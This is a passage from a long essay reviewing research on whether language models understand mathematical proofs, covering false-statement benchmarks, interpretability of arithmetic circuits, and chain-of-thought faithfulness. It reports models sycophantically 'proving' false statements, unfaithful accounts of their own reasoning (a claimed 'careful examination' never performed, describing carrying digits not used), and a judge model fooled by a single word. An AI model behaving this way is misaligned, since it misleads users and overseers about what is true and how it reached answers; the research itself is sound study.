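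Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tried to reduce the burden of notation by using a proof language simple enough to explain in a short prompt and a checker that tolerates small slips and looks for the first real error. They tested 24 models and found that a model would often make a logical mistake in its own proof, then reject the same step when shown it alone. This resembles Opus 5's missing hypotheses. These are real failures, but the model is failing to use an ability it has. People do this too, which is why it helps to check a proof again the next day.

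Many of these results also depend on judgments by other language models. Petrov and colleagues used a majority vote of three answers from GPT-5-mini, which agreed with human labels 95% of the time. If about 5% of the labels are wrong, GPT-5's rate of 29.0% could hardly be below 24%, so the main finding would still hold, but differences of two or three points between closely ranked models may be due to labelling errors.

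Wang and colleagues gave a judge from a different company five rewrites that had widened a claim without any note of the change. The judge accepted all five because it treated the word "module" as such a note. They then required the judge to quote the words that stated the restriction, and used a script to check that the quotation appeared in the text. With the new instructions, the judge accepted none of the five. Tests that use Lean as the judge, as Li's does, avoid this problem, but only for questions whose answers are formal proofs.

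These studies mainly compare models with each other or with a perfect score, so it is easy to mistake ordinary errors for signs of something peculiar to machines. Students who read "Show that" on an exam have good reason to trust the examiner, and some would surely produce a proof of a false statement. GPT-5's rate of 29.0% would look normal if olympiad contestants did this 30% of the time, but alarming if they did it 2% of the time.

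The studies also lag behind current models. GPT-5 was the best model that Petrov and colleagues tested in 2025. The newest models in any of these studies are probably Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wang and colleagues tested. All the studies came out before the proofs of November and December 2026.

Some results suggest that newer models would do better. Petrov and colleagues found that models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false statements (a correlation of −0.62), and Li found that models that reason at length were less affected by strange names. But DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the better problem solvers in Petrov and colleagues' study and also accepted the most false statements, and Wang and colleagues found no reliable difference between weaker and stronger models. The old failure rates may no longer apply, but we can't assume that the failures have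 gone away.

### What a success shows

A good score is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the test itself. The code or data from Li's work, BrokenMath, MathAdv and the study of altered proofs is all online, where developers can train models on it deliberately or by accident. To prevent this, Barman and colleagues advise keeping the answers off the internet.

Petrov and colleagues tried training a small model to resist false statements. They chose training examples from a pool of 13,000 so that nine-tenths dealt with false statements, but the model's sycophancy rate fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The model detected more false statements than before, but still often failed to work out the true theorem. The improvement in detection may partly reflect suspicion rather than an ability to see what is wrong, because a model that rejected every statement would get a perfect score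 on false ones.

Scoring true and false versions together deals with that strategy. Suppose a model gets credit only if it accepts the true version of a statement and also rejects the false one. A model that rejects everything then scores 0, and one that guesses scores 25%. With m versions of a problem and two possible answers to each, the chance of guessing them all correctly is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m,$$

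or about 3% for five versions.

Mathematics also provides an endless supply of new questions. A tester can multiply two large primes that nobody has multiplied before and ask how many fixed points Zagier's map has for the product. A model that has memorized the rule about divisors can answer every question of this kind, so the tester needs new kinds of questions, such as how to repair the proof for 25 or find a similar proof of a different theorem. Barman and colleagues suggest asking questions that nobody can answer yet and marking the responses once the answers are known.

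The choice of questions matters more than their number. The rules that check 30-digit numbers only for the factors 4, 9 and 25 are right about 97% of the time, so they would pass a test of 100 random questions only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A set of rules that failed once in 10,000 times would pass the same test 99% of the time. But a tester who suspected what the rules were could expose the first set with a single question about 49 times a large prime. No finite test excludes every strange rule, as the puzzle about quus shows, but a tester who understands the proof can exclude the rules that a model is likely to have learned.

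Some researchers have proposed teaching as a test of understanding. In a version that Barman and colleagues discuss, an AI system explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart, the system counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that the system might understand the theory but have a poor student, or that both might be equally wrong. They would test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions each time, and test the system separately.

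When a model teaches people a proof, it is essential to test the model separately from its students. If mathematicians learned from a model's explanation how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis works, this would show that the explanation was good. It wouldn't by itself show that the model understood the proof, since students also learn from textbooks, which don't understand what they contain.

Even a well-chosen question leaves some doubt about how a model reached its answer. When ProofBridge changed 5² back to 2², it may have worked out that 5² isn't 4, or it may have reproduced a solution from its training data, since the problem comes from a public collection. Both processes would have produced the same line of Lean. Testers can make recall less likely by using unpublished problems.

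## Evidence from inside the model

Any difference between working out ProofBridge's correction and recalling it must lie inside the model. A mechanistic criterion of understanding requires a system to have internal states that represent the relevant facts and to use them to reach its answers. Dr Decode wanted to compare LOOK-UP and EQUATION in this way. Avigad's theory sets implementation aside but doesn't rule it out as evidence.

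### Reading a model's states and changing them

Language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and update that list layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and then an MLP, a block of simple units called neurons, computes something new from each list separately. Researchers can record every activation and rerun the model as often as they like, neither of which is possible with a human mathematician.

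A probe is a small program that tries to work out a fact about the input from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations x₁, …, x_d by weights, adds a constant, and gives the answer "yes" if

$$w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b>0.$$

Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and test it on new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished clearly true statements from clearly false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B.

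A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies models that judge whether a formal translation of a problem matches a reference version. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the verdicts of two of these models scored about 0.76, but probes of their activations scored 0.90 and 0.88. The models contained information that would have improved their verdicts, but the last stage of processing failed to extract it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats probes only as tests of what a model represents, whether or not the model uses it.

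Interventions test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers can delete an activation, replace it with its value on a different input (patching), or push it in some direction (steering), and then see whether the output changes. Suppose a model is working through Zagier's proof for n = 21, and a probe finds a state that represents whether the number of triples is odd or even. Researchers could switch that state from even to odd and let the model continue. If the model then concluded that the swap has a fixed point, it would be using the state as the proof requires. If it still concluded that the argument fails, it would probably not be using the state.

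An intervention of this sort tests a counterfactual about the model rather than about mathematics, so it avoids the trouble with countermathematicals. Nobody can make 13 composite, but if a model has a state that represents 13 as prime, researchers can change that state so that it represents 13 as composite, then run the model to see what conclusion it produces.

Researchers used the two tools together on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe what two teams found inside it. Linear probes trained to detect black and white discs did badly, but probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, recovered almost the whole board. The model also relied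 on this record of the board. When researchers changed the internal state that represented a single disc, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

Woodward's condition on interventions still requires that the change affect the output only through the state the researchers meant to change. This is hard to guarantee in a language model, because models seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so changing one can change others. Researchers can at least compare the result with that of a random change.

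### A network that adds around a circle

The standard example of a reverse-engineered network is far smaller than any language model in use. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to get almost all the others right.

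Levesque's argument from counting entries doesn't help here, because the network's roughly 226,000 parameters are plenty of room for 12,769 answers. A complete table would also produce the same outputs as a correct method. The network can't have copied the answers to pairs that weren't in its training data, but it might have pieced them together from many partial patterns, and one has to look inside it to find out.

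The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, each number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so that counting from 0 to 113 takes you around the circle k times. The first layer of weights converts a and b into the coordinates of these points, which are the cosines and sines of wa and wb. The middle of the network then combines the coordinates by the rules for adding angles:

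$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

(The right-hand sides have the same pattern as ac − bd and ad + bc in Diophantus's identity, because both come from multiplying complex numbers.)

Finally the network gives every possible answer c a score. Its output weights contain the cosine and sine of wc, and a third rule of the same kind turns these into the cosine of w(a + b − c). The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results with some positive weights α:

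$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. So each term reaches its maximum only if 113 divides k(a + b − c). Since 113 is prime and doesn't divide k, it must divide a + b − c, which means c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle to pick out the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and the answers 8 places away score 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 that make a full turn. The other frequencies give those answers much lower scores. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 5, and the next-highest answers, 29 and 110, score 2.59.

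If this account is right, removing frequency 52 should make the network much less certain, because the same calculation then gives 4 for the right answer and 3.24 for 29 and 110. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies raised the network's error considerably, and removing all five left it no better than guessing. But when they removed everything except those five, the error fell by 70%, so the rest of what the network computed was slightly harmful noise.

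According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer produces the required products of cosines but didn't explain how. The mechanism isn't obvious, because an MLP neuron adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. The 2024 paper's answer is that the neurons together approximate an integral. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies had found different circuits in networks trained on the same sums with different settings. An explanation of one network therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another that behaves the same way.

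### The change from memorizing to computing

Nanda and colleagues repeated their interventions at many points during training. At each point they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs with those frequencies removed.

The network memorized the training pairs in its first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied more and more on the circle, even for pairs it had already memorized, while its error on new pairs hardly changed. Then the memorized answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this jump grokking. It came after the network had gradually built the circuit, though from outside it looks like a sudden insight.

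The training penalized large parameters. Computing answers with the circle takes smaller parameters than storing each answer separately, so the penalty gradually removed the stored answers. Without this penalty or something like it, the networks never switched to the circle.

Someone who tested the network only on new sums at pass 9,000 would have accurately reported no progress. Dr Decode would have reported, also accurately, that the network had most of a correct method, but that memorized answers still outweighed its results. It would be strange, though, to say that the network understood addition modulo 113 while it was still getting most new sums wrong, and this is the usual objection to accounts based only on internal representations. The internal evidence was a better guide to how the network would later perform than to whether it already understood addition.

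### Three kinds of understanding, and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They propose three levels at which a language model might do this, each with its own kind of internal structure.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a single internal feature connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded strongly to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to text about it in several languages, but only weakly to other bridges. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced answers identifying itself as the bridge.

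At the second level, state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects features to represent facts, such as where the bridge is. Some of these connections are fixed after training, while others change as the model processes its input, like Othello-GPT's record of the board.

The third kind, principled understanding, replaces separate facts with one procedure that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that adds modulo 113. They argue that it meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding because it unifies thousands of sums under true geometrical facts and applies those facts correctly to new cases.

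This is convincing as a claim about understanding a set of sums, but it doesn't extend to understanding why the method works. Part of the reason is that 113 is prime. If the modulus were 112, frequency 14 would give the same score to every eighth number, and only another frequency, such as 41, could break the tie. A person who understood the argument about cosines could work this out. The network has no way to represent a different modulus, or the hypothesis that its own modulus is prime. It has a correct method but no proof that the method is correct, much like a child who has learned to carry digits. Beckmann and Queloz would probably accept this, since they call such understanding "crystallized" and distinguish it from the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem.

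Beckmann and Queloz also warn that the clean example isn't typical. A large language model has room for many mechanisms and little pressure to discard the simple ones, so it usually runs several different mechanisms and combines their results. Some reproduce training data, some rely on shallow cues and some carry out a general procedure. They compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely talk to each other.

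In one of their examples, researchers found a circuit in language models that handles the form of a syllogism correctly. Yet the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples, "vegetations" and institutions than an equally valid one about apples, edible fruits and fruits. Mechanisms that respond to whether the sentences sound plausible had outweighed the circuit. A model with that problem could contain everything needed to check a step of a proof and still get the step wrong.

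Researchers can partly separate these mechanisms. Jack Merullo and co-authors looked for parameters that matter a little to many inputs and parameters that matter only to a few inputs. When they removed the second kind, the models became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically. So a model may produce one step of a proof by a general procedure and the next from memory, in which case whether it understands the proof may have no single answer, even on one occasion.

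### Sums from many narrow rules

Ordinary language models also learn to add without special training, but their mechanism seems much less tidy than a circle. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a store of answers.

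Researchers first located the parts of Llama-3-8B that do arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem, replaced some of its activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network then build the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to get most problems right.

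Most of the neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules depend, for example, on whether the first number is even or on how large it is. Each rule that applies to 226 − 68 raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score, though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable type of rule.

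To test whether the model used these rules to solve problems, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They then switched off, for each problem, only neurons for the rules that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

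They also investigated the models' mistakes. When Llama got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons raised the correct answer's score too weakly. Having too few applicable rules was not the cause, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right. They found nothing like grokking in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies throughout its training. The rules accumulated gradually, and no other mechanism seems to have come before them or replaced them.

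Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they decided which patterns counted as rules, so they may have imposed human categories on the network. They also note that the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work column by column as children do. A model that read one digit at a time might have learned something closer to the school method.

Later work makes the rules look less like a random collection. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, and Beckmann and Queloz summarize the result. One path estimates that the sum is around 92, while others compute how it ends, including one that gives the last digit as 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, though, the model describes carrying the one. Combining an estimate with a last digit can work because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate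 is off by less than 5, the nearest of them is the correct sum. If the estimate were 89, the nearest would be 85, which is ten too low.

Circular representations of numbers also appear in ordinary models. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested several kinds of probe on a model as it wrote out its working for word problems. A plain linear probe did poorly at reading the result the model was about to write, but a probe that assumes a circular arrangement reached about 85%, compared with 92% for the best probe. A circle suits the last digit of a sum because adding last digits is addition modulo 10.

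An apparent collection of many rules can also be one rule that nobody has recognized. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, and some researchers concluded that multiplication was messier than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of frequencies. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are put in this order, multiplying them means adding exponents, and the network does this with a few frequencies around a circle.

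Whether many rules that succeed together amount to understanding depends less on their number than on whether some reason guarantees that they cover every case. Beckmann and Queloz's third level requires one compact principle, which rules out a large collection of rules by definition. That seems too strict, because estimating a sum and finding its last digit are two quite different rules, yet anyone who knows why they are jointly sufficient has a good method of addition. Llama's rules lack such a guarantee, since it gets some sums of small numbers wrong. They also differ from the five frequencies, which apply the same procedure five times, and for which anyone can prove that the right answer gets the top score.

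### Shorter proofs from better explanations

We can use proof length to distinguish more exactly between rules that work for a reason and rules that merely happen to work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the better we can explain a network, the shorter a proof we can give of how accurate it is.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, proves exactly how accurate it is. This method takes a great deal of computation but requires no understanding of how the network works.

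When Gross and colleagues looked inside, they found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Even with 9, 9, 9 and 10, where the three smaller numbers are as large as they can be, the 10 gets about 53% of the attention. Using facts like these, they wrote proofs that deal with whole groups of inputs at once:

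| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs every input) | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into three parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the account of attention and copying | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same account, but ignoring that some parts hardly vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Each component does a little that the account of attention and copying omits, and these small errors could in principle add up. In the real networks they don't, but Gross and colleagues know of no short explanation for why they don't, and they see this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee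 was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach because it measures both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

A compact proof measures how well researchers understand a network and is not direct evidence of what the network understands, but it helps with the question about rules. Proving that a table of unrelated answers is accurate requires checking every entry, whereas for the rules about 36 + 59 it would be enough to show that the estimate is never off by 5 or more and that the last digit is always right. If someone could prove something similar for a model's whole collection of arithmetic rules, it would be hard to justify calling that collection a mere bag of tricks. Failing to find such a proof is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have missed the right description, as they did at first with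 multiplication.

### From sums to proofs

A sum has one answer and no plan, so even a complete account of addition would leave out most of what Hamami and Morris mean by understanding a proof. *A Implies B* (2024) comes closer, because it looks inside language models as they start to write very short proofs. A typical problem has two rules: C is true if A or B is true, and E is true if D is true. The model is also told that A and D are true and B is false, and must work out whether C is true.

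A correct proof begins "A is true" and then cites the first rule. To write the first letter, a model has to find the rule that ends in C, identify the facts relevant to it and choose the one that makes it apply. The study covers three models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which wrote correct proofs 70% to 86% of the time. On problems with "or", the errors always began with the first letter, so the study focuses on the moment before the model writes it.

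The main intervention changed only the question, from C to E, so the proof should begin with D instead of A. Patching activations from the altered problem into the original one revealed which attention heads moved the model's answer from A towards D. These heads fall into four groups, which act roughly in sequence. The first locates the relevant rule, the second carries that information to the position where the answer will start, the third looks up the facts, and the fourth selects a letter. More specific changes confirmed these roles. For example, swapping the order of the two rules affected the heads that locate the rule.

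The heads in this circuit do little until the model processes the question. The model then works from the goal to a rule and from the rule to a fact. Hamami and Morris's planner works in the same direction, from an intention to show something to the steps that carry it out. This circuit is the best evidence in this section that a model's steps can depend on their purpose. But the plan contains only one real decision, and the prompt included several solved examples of exactly this type of problem.

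The study also trained three-layer networks on these problems alone. They were almost always right, but they mixed the steps together, using the same components to look up facts and write the proof. They scored better with a less orderly mechanism, so one can't infer a plan-like process from success, even on a problem this simple.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) examines another small network, which learned to find paths through branching diagrams. It too starts at the goal and works backwards, one connection per layer. If the path has more connections than the network has layers, it works back from several points at once and makes an informed guess. It may therefore produce a correct path without tracing all of it.

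For longer mathematical reasoning, the evidence comes mostly from probes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tests whether a model's activations indicate which steps of its reasoning matter most. This is close to an ability on Avigad's list, telling the key points of a proof from the routine ones. On one set of problems, a linear probe classified steps correctly between 73% and 78% of the time, depending on the model, and between 57% and 71% without the surrounding context. So the probe seems to use information about a step's place in the argument as well as its wording. Testing whether the model uses this information to decide what to do next would require interventions.

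*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) studies theorem statements written for different proof checkers, which can look very different even when the mathematics is the same. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study compared the features that Gemma-2-9B activates for each statement, gave more weight to rare ones, and used them to match each Lean statement with its counterpart in another checker. On a scale where 1 means that the correct match always came first, this method scored 0.90 for HOL Light and 0.67 for Metamath, compared with 0.54 and 0.21 for raw activations. Gemma therefore has features that track mathematical content despite large changes in notation, which is what Beckmann and Queloz's first level requires. However, recognizing the same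 theorem in two formal languages does not require being able to prove it.

In *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, Kirtania and Iyer (2025) intervened on models that write Lean proofs. They collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts that described the same proof step with and without an explanation in ordinary language. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction that roughly represents informal reasoning, and added it to the activations of three 7-billion-parameter models while the models wrote new proofs. On 244 competition problems, InternLM2.5-StepProver's success rate rose from 48.2% to 66.4%, but Llemma's rose only from 26.6% to 28.1%, or about four problems. On a much harder set of 657 problems, InternLM2.5-StepProver went from six proofs to seven.

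Random directions didn't have the same effect, so this one evidently matters to how the models write proofs, though it is less clear what it does. The steered models sometimes wrote incorrect informal reasoning followed by a correct Lean proof. In those cases, the steering can't have helped by supplying a correct idea that the model then carried out. It may have made the model more careful or led it to try a wider range of steps. The steering also made some attempts fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

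The evidence gets thinner quickly as the mathematics gets harder. Researchers can derive the correct answer from the mechanism of a network that adds modulo 113. For a proof that uses one rule, they know which parts of the model choose the first letter. For real Lean proofs, they can read some relevant information from inside the model and change its success rate. None of these results explains how a model arrives at an idea like McKay's set of lists. All the models in the studies of proofs are also far weaker than those that settled the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem.

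Better tools might close some of that gap, but a single network may also be the wrong place to look. In Claude's run on Fermat's Last Theorem, much of the plan was in the intermediate statements that the agents shared. Probing any one agent would miss that part of the plan, which people can read in the shared files.

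## Whether a model's explanation of a proof matches how it produced it

People can read the files that Claude's agents shared, or ask a model to explain its proof. What they learn from the explanation depends on whether it covers why the theorem holds, why the proof is arranged as it is, or how the model arrived at the proof.

In Zagier's proof, it is easy to tell apart why the theorem holds, why the proof is arranged as it is, and how Zagier found it. The theorem holds because, for a prime p = 4k + 1, one involution on S has exactly one fixed point, so the other must have a fixed point too. Dijkstra's derivation explains the arrangement by giving a reason for choosing S. Neither explains how Zagier found the proof, and Dijkstra's reason would be just as good if Zagier had found S by accident.

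A model's explanation of its own answer is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. So only an account of how the model arrived at a proof can be unfaithful. A model that gives a wrong reason why the theorem is true has made a mathematical mistake, which readers can find without knowing anything about the model.

A model could explain a theorem and how its proof is arranged well while being wrong about how it produced the proof. If a model found a proof by luck and worked out the plan afterwards, its explanation would be unfaithful only if it presented that plan as the way it had found the proof. An explanation such as "I submitted 500 attempts and the kernel accepted the last one" could be perfectly faithful and show no understanding of the proof.

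### Describing a sum

A clear example of an unfaithful explanation is Claude 3.5's account of how it added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but in 2025 Anthropic found that it had combined an estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. The account correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. This is probably because the training text contained many explanations of carrying and no descriptions of Claude's internal computation.

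The two methods give the same answer when they work, but they go wrong in different ways. Someone using the school method on 31 + 42 is unlikely to be off by ten, because there is nothing to carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit could be off by ten if its estimate was poor.

Claude did this sum without writing any working. A current model writes out its reasoning before it gives a proof, and this text helps to produce the proof, but the model may not use every step it writes.

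### Steps that the answer doesn't depend on

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can solve a problem with one intermediate step. In perfect stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the intermediate step the model has written, while in skip-step reasoning it depends only on the original problem. If the intermediate step and the answer are both correct, the text is the same in both cases.

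We can distinguish stepwise from skip-step reasoning by changing an intermediate step. Suppose a model works out 3 × 4 + 5 by writing "12 + 5" and then "17". If we replace the 12 with 13 and let the model continue, it will write 18 if it uses the written step and 17 if it skips it. The test is harder to interpret for proofs because later steps often refer back to the hypotheses, so they shouldn't depend only on the line before. A model may also correct the altered line without saying so, as many did when Gui and colleagues changed 2² to 5².

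*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, a model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already settled on. In the second kind, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. A correct answer doesn't rule out either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, although models tended to be less certain of answers that depended more on irrelevant steps.

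Asking a question in both directions can expose post-hoc reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did this with 4,834 pairs of factual questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India can't be south of an Argentine salt flat, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those responses included the claim that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. If the argument about hemispheres had produced the first answer, it should have produced a "yes" to the second question.

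Arcuschin and colleagues classed between 0.04% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) and 13.49% (GPT-4o-mini) of pairs as unfaithful. In some pairs, the model may have recalled different facts when the wording changed. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model kept the same facts and changed its argument.

### Leaps in answers to Putnam problems

Arcuschin and colleagues also studied problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates. One problem from 2024 asks for which positive integers n the equation

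$$2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. For n = 1 there is one, a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3. For n = 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a = 1 and b = 2, got 14, and noted that this isn't 4 times the square of an integer. It then announced that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards.

The answer is right, but one failed attempt doesn't prove it. For n ≥ 3, a proof could go as follows. Since 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, so is 3bⁿ, and therefore b is even. Then 4 divides 4cⁿ − 3bⁿ, which is 2aⁿ, so a is even. Now 8 divides 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ, which is 4cⁿ, so c is even. Halving all three gives a smaller solution of the same equation, and the argument can be repeated, but positive integers can't keep getting smaller forever. For n = 2, a similar argument works with 3 in place of 2, because a square never leaves remainder 2 when divided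 by 3.

Changing the 4 to a 5 exposes the gap in Claude's reasoning. Now a = b = c = 1 is a solution for every n, and the real proof no longer works because its first step needs the right-hand side to be even, which 5cⁿ needn't be. But a = 1 and b = 2 still give 14, which isn't 5 times a square either, so Claude's stated reason would support the same conclusion even though it is now false.

Arcuschin and colleagues searched for such leaps systematically. They started with a collection of 326 problems and selected the 215 whose answers are hard to guess. They gave these problems to two models from each of three developers, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't, and kept only the responses with correct answers. A language model picked out the steps that each argument relied on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it was clearly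 illogical, and the researchers reviewed by hand every response that met all eight criteria.

All three developers' reasoning models took fewer unacknowledged leaps than their ordinary counterparts, by 17.1 percentage points. With a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 18.7 points. Memorized solutions can't fully explain the leaps, because the method also flagged 17 cases on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, and 14 of them held up on review. Of the new answers generated for problems that had produced a leap, 65% contained one again, compared with 18.8% overall.

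It is clearer that these answers contain leaps than that they are unfaithful. Claude's phrase "careful examination" is a claim about what it did, but no examination appears in the text. Arcuschin and colleagues add that the strongest models recognize the same steps as illogical when shown them separately. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often make a mistake in a proof and later reject the same step, so the models may be failing to use an ability rather than misreporting how they produced the proof.

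Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Putnam study with newer models. Its results suggest that longer reasoning reduces leaps in logic, but Arcuschin and colleagues expect them to continue as long as training rewards only correct final answers. A Lean kernel would reject such leaps in a formal proof, but it doesn't check the model's English explanation of the proof.

### Correct definitions that the model doesn't apply

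A model can also explain a concept correctly and then use it wrongly. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that failed to follow it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test understanding, even though it covers only a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore expose nearly all of these misunderstandings. A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must understand the concept. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, the same answers are much weaker evidence that it understands.

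Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They were also wrong about 27% of the time when deciding whether something was an example, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that had also classified several examples correctly did only slightly better on further examples.

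None of the concepts came from pure mathematics, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A mathematical case is easy to imagine, though. The mimic who fills in a template for √n could define "divides" correctly and still write that 8 divides a because 8 divides a².

Many students can also recite the definition of a limit and then misapply it, so in mathematics, stating a definition is poor evidence of understanding even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. A fairer mathematical version of their test would start with something harder to recite, such as repairing a faulty proof.

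A model's explanation is unfaithful if it cites a definition as the reason for a decision the model made in some other way. Stating a definition correctly and then misapplying it isn't unfaithful in itself, because the definition doesn't report what the model did.

### Predicting answers from explanations

Researchers usually can't observe directly what produced a model's answer, so they often test an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. A predictor, which may be another model, sees a question, the studied model's answer, and an altered question. The predictor then predicts the model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it.

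Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers. If the predictor's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the gain is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% has a gain of one third, since it removes 10 of the 30 points of error.

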